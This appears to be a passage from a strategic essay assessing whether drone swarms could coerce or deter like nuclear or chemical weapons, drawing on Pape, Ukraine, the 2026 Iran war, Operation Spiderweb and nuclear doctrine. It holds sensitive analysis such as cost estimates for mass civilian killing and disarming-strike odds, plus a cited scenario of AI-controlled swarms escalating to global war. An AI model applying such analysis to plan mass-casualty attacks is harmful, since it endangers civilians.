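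He concluded that denial is what usually works, and that punishment rarely does, if ever. Killing an enemy's leaders has a poor record too. Even denial rarely saves the attacker much time or expense compared with fighting on to complete victory.

Vietnam is Pape's most instructive case because the United States bombed the same opponent in two separate campaigns, with different results. The bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed. A similar campaign in 1972 killed fewer civilians, yet it helped bring the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations against the South for several years. Pape attributes the difference to the North's shift from guerrilla war, which bombers could do little about, to a conventional invasion, which bombers and the South Vietnamese army together could stop.

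### Objections to Pape

*'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) collects the main criticisms of Pape's work. John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel, thought Pape undervalued attacks on leaders and overlooked that many wars are about more than territory. Barry Watts objected that Pape left too little room for chance and friction. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued that Pape gave bombing no credit for reinforcing other kinds of pressure. Venable and Lukasik add that Pape scores campaigns severely, counting one as a success only if the enemy gives in long before complete defeat. The bombing of Germany therefore counts as a failure, even though it made the Allied advance much easier.

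These objections mostly concern attacks on leaders, transport and industry. They give little support to the view that killing civilians works, and Venable and Lukasik themselves think Pape is most likely right about punishment.

Pape disagrees with Venable and Lukasik about the Kosovo war of 1999. He calls it the one case in a century in which hurting civilians may have had a coercive effect. NATO's bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians, but he thinks Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, gave up the province because he feared a ground invasion, for which NATO had put more than 35,000 troops on the border. Venable and Lukasik argue that air strikes on Serbian forces in Kosovo achieved little, and that Milosevic became willing to negotiate only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. They say Serbs believed NATO was bombing civilians on purpose, which convinced Milosevic that NATO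 would destroy the country's infrastructure. They too say the bombing worked alongside diplomatic and economic pressure.

A more damaging criticism, made in *Does punishment work?*, is that research on air power has studied only high-profile bombing campaigns, in which punishment was likely to fail. If a government gives in to a threat, there is no campaign to study. Pape's cases are therefore good evidence that bombing rarely breaks an enemy who has already decided to resist, but much weaker evidence about whether threats work. A swarm might still be useful as a threat, although that would make it a deterrent or a means of blackmail rather than a way to win a war already under way.

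### Japan in 1945

Japan is the most plausible example of punishment winning a war, since it surrendered before any invasion of its main islands. An Air University article that borrows the title of Pape's book, *Bombing to Win*, argues that punishment rather than denial ended the Pacific war, citing the firebombing of Tokyo, which caused an estimated 100,000 civilian casualties. Small Wars Journal also treats Japan as the clearest exception to the rule that air power alone rarely brings down a determined government, but adds that Japan's surrender took nuclear weapons and the prospect of a Soviet invasion.

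The atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war came within a few days of each other in August 1945, so their timing cannot show which mattered more. The Tokyo raid in March is easier to interpret, because American bombers killed roughly as many people in one night as the swarm in Aguirre's example, and Japan fought on for another five months. If punishment did end the war, it took either the burning of many cities or a new kind of bomb that could destroy a city by itself. Neither suggests that one attack that killed 100,000 people would be enough.

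### Ukraine's cities under attack

Russia's bombardment of Ukraine is the longest test of what large numbers of drones do to a society. Many of the attacks also have military aims, so it isn't a pure test of punishment. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) counts at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026, 95 percent more than a year earlier. Missiles and long-range drones caused 55 percent of those casualties, and short-range drones and glide bombs each caused a little under a fifth. The mission counts 2,957 killed and 17,218 injured in the first ten months of 2026, 63 percent more than in the same months of 2025. UN News reports almost 18,000 killed since February 2022.

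Attacks on power stations and heating in October led the Ukrainian authorities to impose rolling power cuts across the country. *Three days of daylight drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that UN monitors ranked the strikes on Kyiv in the first days of December among the most intense since 2022.

The effect on people's willingness to fight has been modest, and not always what Russia presumably wanted. In an October 2022 survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), 86 percent of respondents wanted to continue the armed struggle even if the shelling went on. *Ukraine’s actions in the event of Russian attempts* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports a KIIS survey from August and September 2026 on what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave people without electricity, heating and sewage that winter. Continued resistance was the choice of 77 percent, while 12 percent would accept any Russian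 demands. Of all regions, Kyiv, under ballistic missile attack since April, had the highest share choosing resistance, at 83 percent.

Grushetskyi, who directs the institute, thinks the strikes backfired because they strengthened Ukrainians' belief that Russia threatens their existence. He points out that the share of people in Kyiv ready to endure the war for as long as necessary rose from 61 to 69 percent by early August. But it had been 72 percent in January, so the rise may have been just a recovery.

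In the latest survey, conducted from 21 November to 2 December, 55 percent of Ukrainians were ready to endure the war as long as necessary, down from 62 or 63 percent in October (Grushetskyi, 2026, *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*). Sampling error would not easily explain the drop. Most of those who left this group seem to have become unsure, as the undecided share rose to 18 percent. Grushetskyi names the attacks on civilians as a possible cause, along with the onset of winter and political events. RBC-Ukraine reports that in the same survey 9 percent called their situation impossible to bear any longer, while 56 percent thought life was tolerable or better.

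The surveys leave out everyone who has gone abroad and may have missed some of the people the attacks affected most. Respondents may also hesitate to sound defeatist on the telephone in wartime. Still, 61 percent in the latest survey absolutely rejected giving up the rest of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in exchange for Western security guarantees, the same share as in October. After almost five years, the bombardment has worn people down somewhat, but it has not brought the surrender that Douhet expected.

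### The Gulf war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader on the opening night and striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This was close to the ideal of American air doctrine, which is to hit so much at once that the enemy's whole system stops working, but Iran's system did not stop working. By August, Just Security judged that five months of uncontested control of the air had brought "extensive destruction but not compliance". The leader's son, thought to be at least as hardline, had taken over. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) called the deal the two sides were then finalising a draw at best for the Americans.

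Iran's own attacks are better evidence for coercion. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argues that Iran gained bargaining power by striking the Gulf states and closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Diplomats and Gulf officials were more cautious in a Reuters report, *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026). They saw the regional balance of power as broadly unchanged, but Iran as emboldened and the Gulf states as less trusting of American protection.

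Iran got this leverage by frightening shipowners and insurers. Traffic through the strait fell 81 percent within a day of the first American and Israeli strikes, according to Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War*, and outbound crude oil trade was down 95 percent by early March. Drones also hit critical infrastructure onshore in Arab states. *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting*, from JINSA, an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel, says defenders intercepted more than 6,000 Iranian drones, but dozens and perhaps hundreds struck such infrastructure.

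None of this depended on killing large numbers of civilians, and it required some selectivity. CFR's *What the Iran War Taught China About Fighting the United States* notes that Iran let its own oil pass through the strait while it shut out others. Unlike an air raid, a closed strait continues to do harm every day, and Iran can offer to end that harm. This keeps H high in the inequality above.

### Why a swarm might be different

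People who expect more from swarms can accept nearly all of this history but deny that it applies to swarms. Past bombing was slow and partial. The Blitz lasted just over eight months, Germany had time to repair and disperse its factories, and Ukraine has had years to build defences and power reserves. Most of a bombed city usually kept working, so its government could believe that the worst was bearable. At October's rate, Russia's attacks would take 22 years to kill 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, whereas a swarm might kill that many before the government could meet more than once.

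The speed of an attack could matter in its own right. Just Security explains that the shock of an air campaign fades because the attacker runs short of munitions and its crews tire, which gives the enemy time to recover between strikes. A swarm doesn't need a crew for each aircraft and could do all its damage at once.

The aftermath could matter more than the first night, as Choussat expects. If people were afraid to go outdoors, a city of several million would soon have no water, food deliveries or working hospitals. The attack would then resemble a siege more than an air raid, and the attacker could offer to lift it, as Iran could offer to reopen the strait. The fall in shipping shows that fear can stop normal life well before an attacker destroys much. In a small country where most people live in one city, the government might have little left to defend.

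On this view, the firebombing of Tokyo is weaker evidence than it seems. Firebombing escalated gradually, so Japan's leaders had months to get used to it. If the atomic bombs shocked them into surrender, it was partly because one aircraft could now destroy a city and might do so again the next day. A swarm that emptied a city in two days might have the same effect.

This argument is serious and nobody can rule it out, but it depends on several conditions. The attacker would have to hold back enough drones to threaten a second city, which on the earlier estimates means hundreds of thousands more. The threat would have to still work after the evacuations, because people who have fled a city can no longer be held hostage there. The victim's government would have to be able to meet and order its army to stop fighting. Finally, neither the victim nor an ally could have the means to retaliate on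 the same scale.

The two views differ on what a government will do when its army can still hold its ground but its people are being harmed very quickly. Pape's theory implies that it will usually fight on, but if speed matters, it should give in. Japan's surrender can't settle this because its military position was already desperate. Better evidence would come from wars in which the rate of harm jumped while the front didn't move. Ukraine this winter may become one of them, though at a far lower level of killing. If people's willingness to endure the war falls sharply in the places under the heaviest attack and recovers when attacks ease, speed matters. If it declines gradually everywhere as the war goes on, the cause is more likely exhaustion.

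Historians could also search records for governments that gave in to threats before any bombs fell. Such cases would address the complaint in *Does punishment work?* more directly than another study of bombing campaigns. Opinion polls are less helpful. KIIS asked about "some people" losing heating and electricity "for a time", which is much less severe than a capital becoming uninhabitable.

### Swarms that can tell targets apart

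Pape's findings suggest that swarms would be more useful against armies than against cities. He argues that precision weapons added little to an attacker's power to punish, because large numbers of unguided bombs could already destroy a city, but that they made attacks on armies more effective. In 1991, by his figures, six weeks of air strikes killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers, persuaded another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment behind the front. Iraqi units were easy targets from the air if they massed and could not stop the ground attack if they scattered. Cheap autonomous weapons could extend such attacks to many more targets, but only if they could find a tank or a command post and avoid hitting other things.

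*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published around the end of 2024, examines how Replicator could be used against a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan. Replicator is a Pentagon programme, announced in 2023, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The US Navy would need the help, because war games suggest that it could lose dozens of ships and that American forces could run out of long-range munitions within the first week. Expendable drones could operate nearer the Chinese mainland than commanders would want to send crews, and China would have to spread its defences across many more targets.

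This is a strategy of denial, in which the drones would help by sinking the ships that carry an invasion force. Killing people in Chinese cities would do nothing to stop those ships. An indiscriminate swarm would be little more useful to China, which wants to rule Taiwan and would still have to get an army across the strait. Over the strait, such a swarm would endanger everyone's ships, including its owner's.

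The Belfer Center doesn't expect these weapons to decide the war by themselves. It says they cannot fully replace the firepower of traditional forces, and that Chinese guns, jammers and directed-energy weapons would limit their effect. It also thought fully autonomous versions were at least five years away. AI has advanced quickly since then, but better software doesn't solve the shortage of battery power or the lack of real data on how Chinese forces would fight. A race to build such weapons might favour China, which makes more commercial drones at lower cost.

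Jamming creates the hardest problem. Drones that depend on a radio link would be least reliable where the United States most needed them, so it would need drones that can choose targets alone. The study therefore says the drones would have to apply the law of armed conflict and their commanders' rules of engagement themselves. It recommends that military lawyers and targeting specialists help train the software. People would still supply the judgement, but months before the battle and for situations they had to anticipate.

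That might work for an invasion fleet, where most of the ships in a given area are plainly hostile. It works much less well for a blockade, which the study considers China's most likely strategy. China would send coastguard ships and its maritime militia, and try to stay below open combat. A drone might correctly identify a militia boat and still start a war by sinking it. The study expects senior American officials to keep autonomous weapons out of most of that confrontation, because they fear escalation and cannot see how the software reaches its decisions. The exceptions would be gathering intelligence and perhaps laying advanced mines.

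## Comparing swarms with nuclear weapons as a deterrent

Killing civilians with a swarm would probably be a poor way to win a war already under way, but the threat of it might stop a war from starting. A threat deters only if the other side believes it. A government planning an attack has to judge whether the victim's weapons would survive, whether they would get through, and whether the victim would dare to use them. Roughly, it holds back when

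s × a × w × H > G

Here s is the share of the victim's weapons that would survive a first strike, a is the share of the surviving weapons that would reach their targets, w is the chance that the victim retaliates, H is the harm the whole arsenal could do, and G is what the attacker hopes to gain.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a nuclear arsenal has an H of 10,000, 10 percent of it survives, 90 percent of the surviving weapons arrive, and its owner is 50 percent likely to use it. The expected punishment is 450. Now suppose a swarm has an H of 100, 50 percent of it survives, 25 percent of the surviving drones arrive, and its owner is 90 percent likely to use it. The expected punishment is about 11, which might deter an attack for a small prize but not for a large one. The formula understates the nuclear punishment because it assumes that harm is proportional to the number of weapons that arrive,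 when the first few nuclear weapons do most of the damage.

### The two weapons side by side

The table compares a large nuclear arsenal with an indiscriminate swarm of small drones. The cost figures are the ones discussed earlier.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Indiscriminate swarm | Effect on the swarm as a deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction per weapon | One can destroy a city | One usually kills one person at most | Weakens it |
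| Speed | Missiles arrive in 10 to 30 minutes and do their damage at once | Minutes from nearby, hours from far away | Weakens it against distant enemies |
| Range | Up to intercontinental | Short, unless the owner pays for larger drones | Weakens it |
| Certainty of arrival | High against existing defences | Unknown, and changes with each new defence | Weakens it |
| Survival of a first strike | High for submarines at sea | Drones are easy to scatter but fragile, and huge stocks need a lot of storage | Could go either way |
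| Visibility to the enemy | Enemies can estimate numbers without finding every weapon | Enemies cannot check numbers, software or readiness | Weakens it |
| Attribution | Few possible culprits | More possible culprits, though wreckage gives clues | Matters little for a threat, but may help a secret attacker |
| Ability to stop or recall | Possible for bombers, not for ballistic missiles | Depends on the design | No recall makes the threat firmer but mistakes worse |
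| Cost | About $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, without the aircraft | About $650 million to kill 100,000 people, on battlefield figures from Ukraine | Weakens it for states that already have nuclear weapons |
| Ease of acquisition | Needs uranium or plutonium and a costly programme | Needs neither, but needs mass production and difficult software | Strengthens it for states without nuclear weapons |

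Short range makes small drones less useful than nuclear missiles for deterring a distant enemy. An intercontinental missile can threaten its target from home for decades. Small drones can reach only nearby targets, so their owner would have to move them close to the enemy beforehand. The enemy might find them, and would have good reason to think an attack was starting. Larger drones can fly from home, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Ukraine stops most of the ones Russia sends.

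A deterrent also has to be visible enough to frighten an enemy but hidden enough to survive an attack. Nuclear powers have mostly managed both. After September 2022, Russia stopped sharing data under New START, its arms control treaty with the United States, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even so, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) could still estimate from satellite images and other open sources that Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its stockpile. A swarm stored in warehouses would be much harder to estimate, because only software makes the drones a swarm. The owner could demonstrate a few hundred drones, but that would not prove that half a million would work together in an attack.

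Kallenborn thought that investigators would struggle to trace an operator who was far from the attack, but that fallen drones would provide clues. This difficulty matters mainly to a state that hopes to attack without retaliation, because a state that uses swarms as a deterrent wants its enemy to know whose weapons they are. Few countries could build hundreds of thousands of armed drones, so an attack with a swarm that large would leave a short list of suspects.

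Swarms have one advantage that the table leaves out. Kallenborn points out that the owner can vary the size of the attack, from a handful of drones as a warning to hundreds of thousands against a city. A nuclear threat over a minor dispute is hard to believe because the attack would be far out of proportion to the dispute. In the formula, w is higher for a small swarm attack than for a small nuclear one, though H is also much lower.

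### Has Kallenborn's finding held?

Kallenborn concluded in 2020 that swarms could cause mass casualties, especially among unprotected people, but would be poor strategic deterrents. He judged weapons by how much harm they could cause, the defences against them, their stealth, and how long they could keep up an attack. He argued that a strategic deterrent has to be reliable, and that an enemy can stop drones in many ways, including with guns, nets, jamming and other drones. He cited Bard College's Drone Center, which had counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. By contrast, even a very strong shelter would protect people from only some of a nuclear weapon's effects, and only if they had enough warning to reach it. He repeated his conclusion in a later talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland.

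Evidence since then partly supports Kallenborn. By its own figures, Ukraine stopped about nine in ten Russian drones in May 2026. But a count of products on the market does not show how many of them work, and Kallenborn himself cited modelling in which a few drones got past a warship's defences. Autonomy also makes jamming less useful, and jet-powered drones lowered Ukraine's interception rate for a time.

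Swarms deter poorly because defences are fairly good and each drone that gets past them does limited harm. This is probably a better reason for his conclusion than the existence of defences alone. Nuclear bombers also had to fly through air defences in the early years of the Cold War, and they still deterred, because a single bomber that got through could destroy a city. In one night in May 2026, 23 Russian drones hit sites in Ukraine and the war went on as before, whereas 23 nuclear warheads would have destroyed the country.

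This makes the size of the threat very uncertain. A swarm that would kill 100,000 people if a quarter of its drones got through would kill about 20,000 if 5 percent did, and about 4,000 if 1 percent did. A government that wants to attack has a strong motive to believe the lowest figure, and the swarm's owner can't convincingly disprove it without using the weapon.

Shared software adds to the doubt, because a swarm in which every drone runs the same program might work perfectly or hardly at all. Kallenborn warned that an enemy could disable even a massive swarm by attacking its information systems. An owner who privately suspected that its swarm would fail would be less willing to risk a war by relying on it. Nuclear powers guard against this kind of failure by keeping different weapons on land, at sea and in the air, so that an enemy who finds a way to defeat one kind can't defeat them all.

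Choussat, however, thinks swarms could give rogue states a non-nuclear way to threaten superpowers. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a discussion of his essay on the online forum LessWrong, includes the argument that drones have a deterrent value that ordinary munitions never had, because no other small payload short of a nuclear weapon could threaten a meaningful fraction of a large city.

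A weapon with a modest H might still deter a superpower from invading. Analysts have long thought that North Korea's artillery, much of it within range of Seoul, helped deter an attack before the country had nuclear weapons. A regime that expects an invasion to destroy it has little left to lose, so its threat is easy to believe, and the invader may not want the war very badly. Twenty thousand expected deaths in an ally's capital could be enough to make a superpower leave such a regime alone, but would not make it surrender something vital.

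Kallenborn's finding still looks right for rivalries between great powers, where the stakes are high and both sides can afford defences. It is less certain for a weak state that only needs to make an invader's likely losses outweigh its gains. No government has openly tried to deter another with an indiscriminate swarm, so neither view has been tested in practice.

### Swarms that nobody can call back

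In a 2015 paper, Jeremy Straub compared swarms of autonomous robots that nobody can recall with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked first. According to Kallenborn, the paper considers a few scenarios in which such swarms would serve as something like weapons of mass destruction.

Weapons that nobody can stop after launch seem to solve an old problem with deterrence. A leader whose country is already in ruins has little to gain from retaliating, so an enemy might gamble that the leader won't. If the weapons are already on their way, the leader can no longer call off the retaliation.

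Removing the recall signal matters only after launch, because a leader can still decide not to release a swarm that has no off switch. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled either, so the swarm adds nothing new in this respect. To remove doubt about whether it would launch, a state would have to make the launch automatic, and even the Soviet Perimeter system left the last step to people.

A swarm's attack could last longer than a missile's. If a swarm could keep attacking for days and its owner could not stop it, the victim would have no reason to give in. A swarm that cannot be recalled is therefore useful almost only as a threat that never has to be carried out.

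Two rivals could deter each other with such swarms only if both swarms could survive a surprise attack and keep getting through defences for as long as the rivalry lasted. Defences against drones have changed within months in Ukraine, and if one side found a good defence first, it could attack without much fear. By contrast, no country has come close to being able to stop a large nuclear attack. Each side would also have to know that the other's swarm worked and could not be recalled, which is hard to prove about software.

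Accidents would also have to be extremely rare. If each side had a 0.5 percent chance each year of releasing its swarm by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 years would be about 26 percent. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear weapons, but armed forces have spent decades building safeguards for them. Kallenborn adds that a rogue swarm might stray into a neutral country and draw that country into the war.

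*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which rival states hand control of tens of millions of drones to AI systems that attack automatically whenever an enemy crosses a red line. The conflicts multiply until a global war kills almost everyone. The scenario requires governments to adopt rigid rules for retaliation and keep them after the first disasters. This is a strong assumption, although governments have kept some alarming rules for a long time.

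Russell argued in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* that mature autonomous weapons would be as unstoppable as nuclear missiles and would bring back a standoff like the Cold War. He allowed that people would probably develop countermeasures. Ukraine's experience suggests that they do so quickly, which would help protect cities but make deterrence based on mutual fear of swarms less stable.

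### The attack on Russia's bombers

A swarm might matter more to the nuclear balance if it could destroy nuclear weapons on the ground. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine came closer to this than anyone had before, when its security service sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and the drones took off from inside Russia, near their targets. President Zelenskyy said that each drone had its own pilot. The drones had some autonomy and attacked in large numbers, but they were not a swarm.

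Ukraine gave the highest estimate of the damage. Vasyl Malyuk, who headed its security service, said the operation had destroyed 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). Zelenskyy said about half of the 41 were beyond repair, as Komersant's *US denies Ukraine's figures on downed Russian planes* reports. Ukraine also said it had hit 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers.

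Independent imagery supports a smaller number. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) estimates that Russia likely lost seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and one cargo plane. Kristensen and colleagues give the same figures for the bombers and add one Tu-95 reportedly damaged. American officials quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) thought Ukraine had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10.

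Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Defence analysts at Janes, cited in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, counted at least 22 aircraft destroyed or heavily damaged. A burned-out bomber is easy to see in satellite images, but a plane with damaged electronics may look intact.

Even by the lowest estimates, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it sent. The seven Tu-95MS bombers were about 13 percent of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists had estimated were in service, although that estimate was uncertain. Liang reports that General David Allvin, the US Air Force's chief of staff, publicly wondered what the United States would do if someone attacked it in the same way.

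Russia responded to Operation Spider's Web with conventional weapons and did not use nuclear ones. Putin told President Trump that Moscow would have to respond, according to Daily Sabah. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider's Web yet to come* (2025) reported that a week after the attack, American officials still expected a "vicious and unrelenting" retaliation of several kinds, while Russia went on bombing Ukrainian cities.

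Russia also moved its aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues found that most of the Tu-95s now stay at Ukrainka, a base in Russia's far east, and that Russia has scattered its Tu-160s, the other type of strategic bomber. Moving aircraft had not made them safe before. After a drone destroyed a Tu-22M3 at one base in 2023, Russia moved that base's other Tu-22M3s to Olenegorsk in the far north, where Ukraine destroyed four Tu-95s two years later.

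People disagreed about the nuclear danger. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said that an attack on part of a rival's nuclear triad (its weapons on land, at sea and in the air) raises the risk because nobody knows how the rival will react. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the operation showed how vulnerable Russia's strategic forces are, but that such attacks in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response.

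One case is weak support for such a firm rule. These bombers had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine (more than 3,000 missiles, according to an official quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe), so Russia could treat their loss as part of the conventional war. Its nuclear-missile submarines have not been used this way, so an attack on them would look much more like preparation for a nuclear strike.

### Submarines, silos and mobile launchers

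In *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Meduza asked Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, what prevents Ukraine from attacking missile silos and submarines in the same way.

Whether small drones can destroy nuclear forces depends largely on how those forces are built and based. A parked bomber is large, fragile and full of fuel, and it stands in the open at a known base. A silo is also easy to find, but its missile sits underground behind concrete and steel designed to withstand nearby nuclear explosions, which are far more powerful than a small drone's charge. Mobile launchers are nearly as fragile as bombers, but their crews can move and hide them.

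A submarine at sea is the hardest to find, and the area to search grows quickly with time. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 181,000 square kilometres a day after it was last detected. After two days the area is four times as large. Aerial drones cannot see into deep water, and underwater drones are slow and can sense only what is near them. A submarine in port lacks this protection, so countries that rely on submarines try to keep at least one at sea.

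Bombers also carry only a small part of Russia's nuclear force. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 deployed warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Destroying every bomber and every weapon stored at the bases would remove 11 percent of the deployed warheads and leave almost 1,600.

A full disarming strike is even harder because Russia keeps the missiles in its silos and on its submarines ready to launch within minutes. Drones that took hours to arrive would give Russia time to fire. Drones released nearby would need to reach every launcher across a very large country at almost the same moment, without anyone noticing the preparations.

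A disarming strike also has to be nearly perfect. If an attacker has an independent probability q of destroying each of n launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is qⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker facing 100 launchers would more likely than not miss at least one, and one might be enough to destroy a city. A state with only 20 launchers is much more vulnerable. These estimates treat each launcher's survival as independent of the others', which overstates the attacker's chances in some cases and understates them in others. One mistaken belief about where launchers hide could spoil the whole attack, while cutting the launchers off from their commanders might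 disable them all at once.

Better AI could weaken some of these protections. Software that compares satellite images with other sensor data could help an attacker track mobile launchers, and a swarm could then search a wide area at once. Mobile launchers therefore seem to be the part of a second-strike force most at risk from swarms. AI helps less with finding submarines, because software cannot analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up. It might extract fainter signals from the noise of the sea, but the few navies that know how well this works keep it secret.

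Crises may become more dangerous even before a state can track its rival's launchers, because a government that merely suspects it is being tracked may plan to fire early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may also shorten the time to respond and make failures harder to deal with. The suspicion would be most dangerous in states with small arsenals, since the table suggests that it could be correct.

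### What nuclear states say they would do

As long as some of the target's nuclear weapons would survive a swarm attack, the attacker has to consider the risk of retaliation. Suppose it values the potential gains from the attack at 50 and the damage from nuclear retaliation at 10,000. The attack makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.5%. An attacker that had just killed 100,000 people in a nuclear state could hardly be confident that the chance was so low.

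Russia has been the most explicit about drones. On 25 September 2024, Putin announced that a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border could become grounds for nuclear use (Arms Control Association, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). Previously, this condition covered only ballistic missiles. Russia made the change official that November in *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024).

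Other conditions in the doctrine could also cover a swarm. Russia may respond with nuclear weapons to an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, so the argument over what that term covers could have serious consequences. It may also respond this way to attacks on infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear forces, or to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. According to TASS, Russia's state news agency, Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack.

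Russia's conduct since then shows that these conditions commit it to little. Ukraine has nuclear-armed supporters and has repeatedly sent large numbers of drones across the border, including 1,336 in one November night by Russia's count. On a plain reading, that is a massed launch, yet Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. The doctrine itself calls nuclear use an "extreme and necessary measure", as Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes, and leaves the decision to the president. Russia's restraint so far is also weak evidence of how it would respond to a swarm that kills a city's inhabitants, because Ukraine's drones have mostly hit refineries and airfields.

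Other nuclear powers have been vaguer. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open the option of using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians or on nuclear forces. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2021 it reserved the right to review that promise if emerging technologies came to have an impact comparable to chemical or biological weapons. Swarms would be an obvious example of such a technology. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. That appears to rule out a nuclear response to a swarm, but an attacker would take a large risk by relying on it.

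### Where the nuclear limit weakens

A threat of nuclear retaliation is much less believable when the attack is small. By discouraging rivals from fighting a major war, nuclear weapons can make them feel safer fighting minor ones, which political scientists call the stability-instability paradox. Harvard Political Review's *Swarm Robotics and the Future of the Military* applies this paradox to swarms, arguing that no rational state would attack American soil directly, but that one with better swarms could put the United States on the defensive elsewhere.

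An attacker could limit a swarm's size to keep the harm below the level it thought would bring a nuclear response. But it would then give up most of what makes the weapon comparable to WMD, because an attack that small would probably not disarm a nuclear power or force it to surrender.

The attacker might misjudge where that level is. *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer* (Klare, 2023) argues that if swarms could inflict a catastrophic defeat on the battlefield, the losing side would find it harder to resist using nuclear weapons. On this argument, the more effective a swarm was against a nuclear state's army, the more reason that state would have to escalate, even if the swarm attacked only soldiers.

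A country without nuclear weapons could not deter a swarm attack by threatening the attacker's survival. It could retaliate with conventional missiles, or with a swarm if it had one. If the attacker were a nuclear power, the victim would also have to fear that retaliating might bring a nuclear strike. A swarm could come closest to giving a decisive advantage in this situation, at least against a small neighbour with most of its people in one or two cities.

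A nuclear power that has promised to defend the victim might retaliate on its behalf, but it would risk its own cities by doing so. According to Harvard Political Review, American threats to use nuclear weapons over Eastern Europe during the Cold War were not credible for this reason. An attacker could gamble that the victim's allies would not start a nuclear war over drones, particularly if they had never said whether they considered a swarm a weapon of mass destruction.

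## Comparing swarms with chemical weapons as a deterrent

Chemical weapons have a long record as a deterrent, which swarms lack. Kallenborn ranked swarms alongside chemical weapons, and in several ways swarms are more like them than like nuclear weapons. Gas does terrible harm to people without masks and much less to soldiers who have them. Drones would probably also do much more harm to an unprepared city than to a prepared army. The effects of gas are hard to predict because they depend on wind, rain and temperature. A swarm's effects would be hard to predict too, because they would depend on weather, shelter and the state of the defences. Both weapons are also unable to destroy a missile silo.

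### What gas did in the First World War

On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium and opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but they didn't have enough reserves ready to exploit it. Within days Allied soldiers were breathing through wet cloth, and proper masks followed. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war, and sometimes harmed their own troops with it. At Loos in September 1915, some British gas drifted back over British troops.

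On the figures quoted earlier, gas killed about 90,000 people, or roughly 1 percent of the nine to ten million soldiers who died in the war. The usual estimates are that some 56,000 of the gas deaths were in the Russian army, which was slow to get good masks, and that about 13 percent of Russian gas casualties died, compared with about 4 percent of British ones. The Russian records are poor, but such a large gap suggests that gas mainly killed unprepared soldiers. A swarm may also be most dangerous the first time anyone uses one, so a four-year average for soldiers who mostly had masks is a poor guide to how many people a first swarm attack on a city would kill.

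### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Governments expected the next war to be worse, and Britain had issued about 38 million gas masks to civilians by September 1939. Germany later made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. Yet no army used gas on a large scale on Europe's battlefields, and historians disagree about why.

Some think both sides feared retaliation. President Roosevelt promised in June 1943 to answer gas with gas, and German experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Others think gas had little military value, because it would have slowed a fast-moving army's own advance, and the German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect from it. Still others point to a taboo, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons in war and many officers thought them dishonourable.

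A taboo doesn't explain Germany's restraint well, because the same government was murdering people in gas chambers. A taboo also didn't stop Winston Churchill from asking his planners in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, mainly on practical grounds. The other two explanations are easier to check against other wars.

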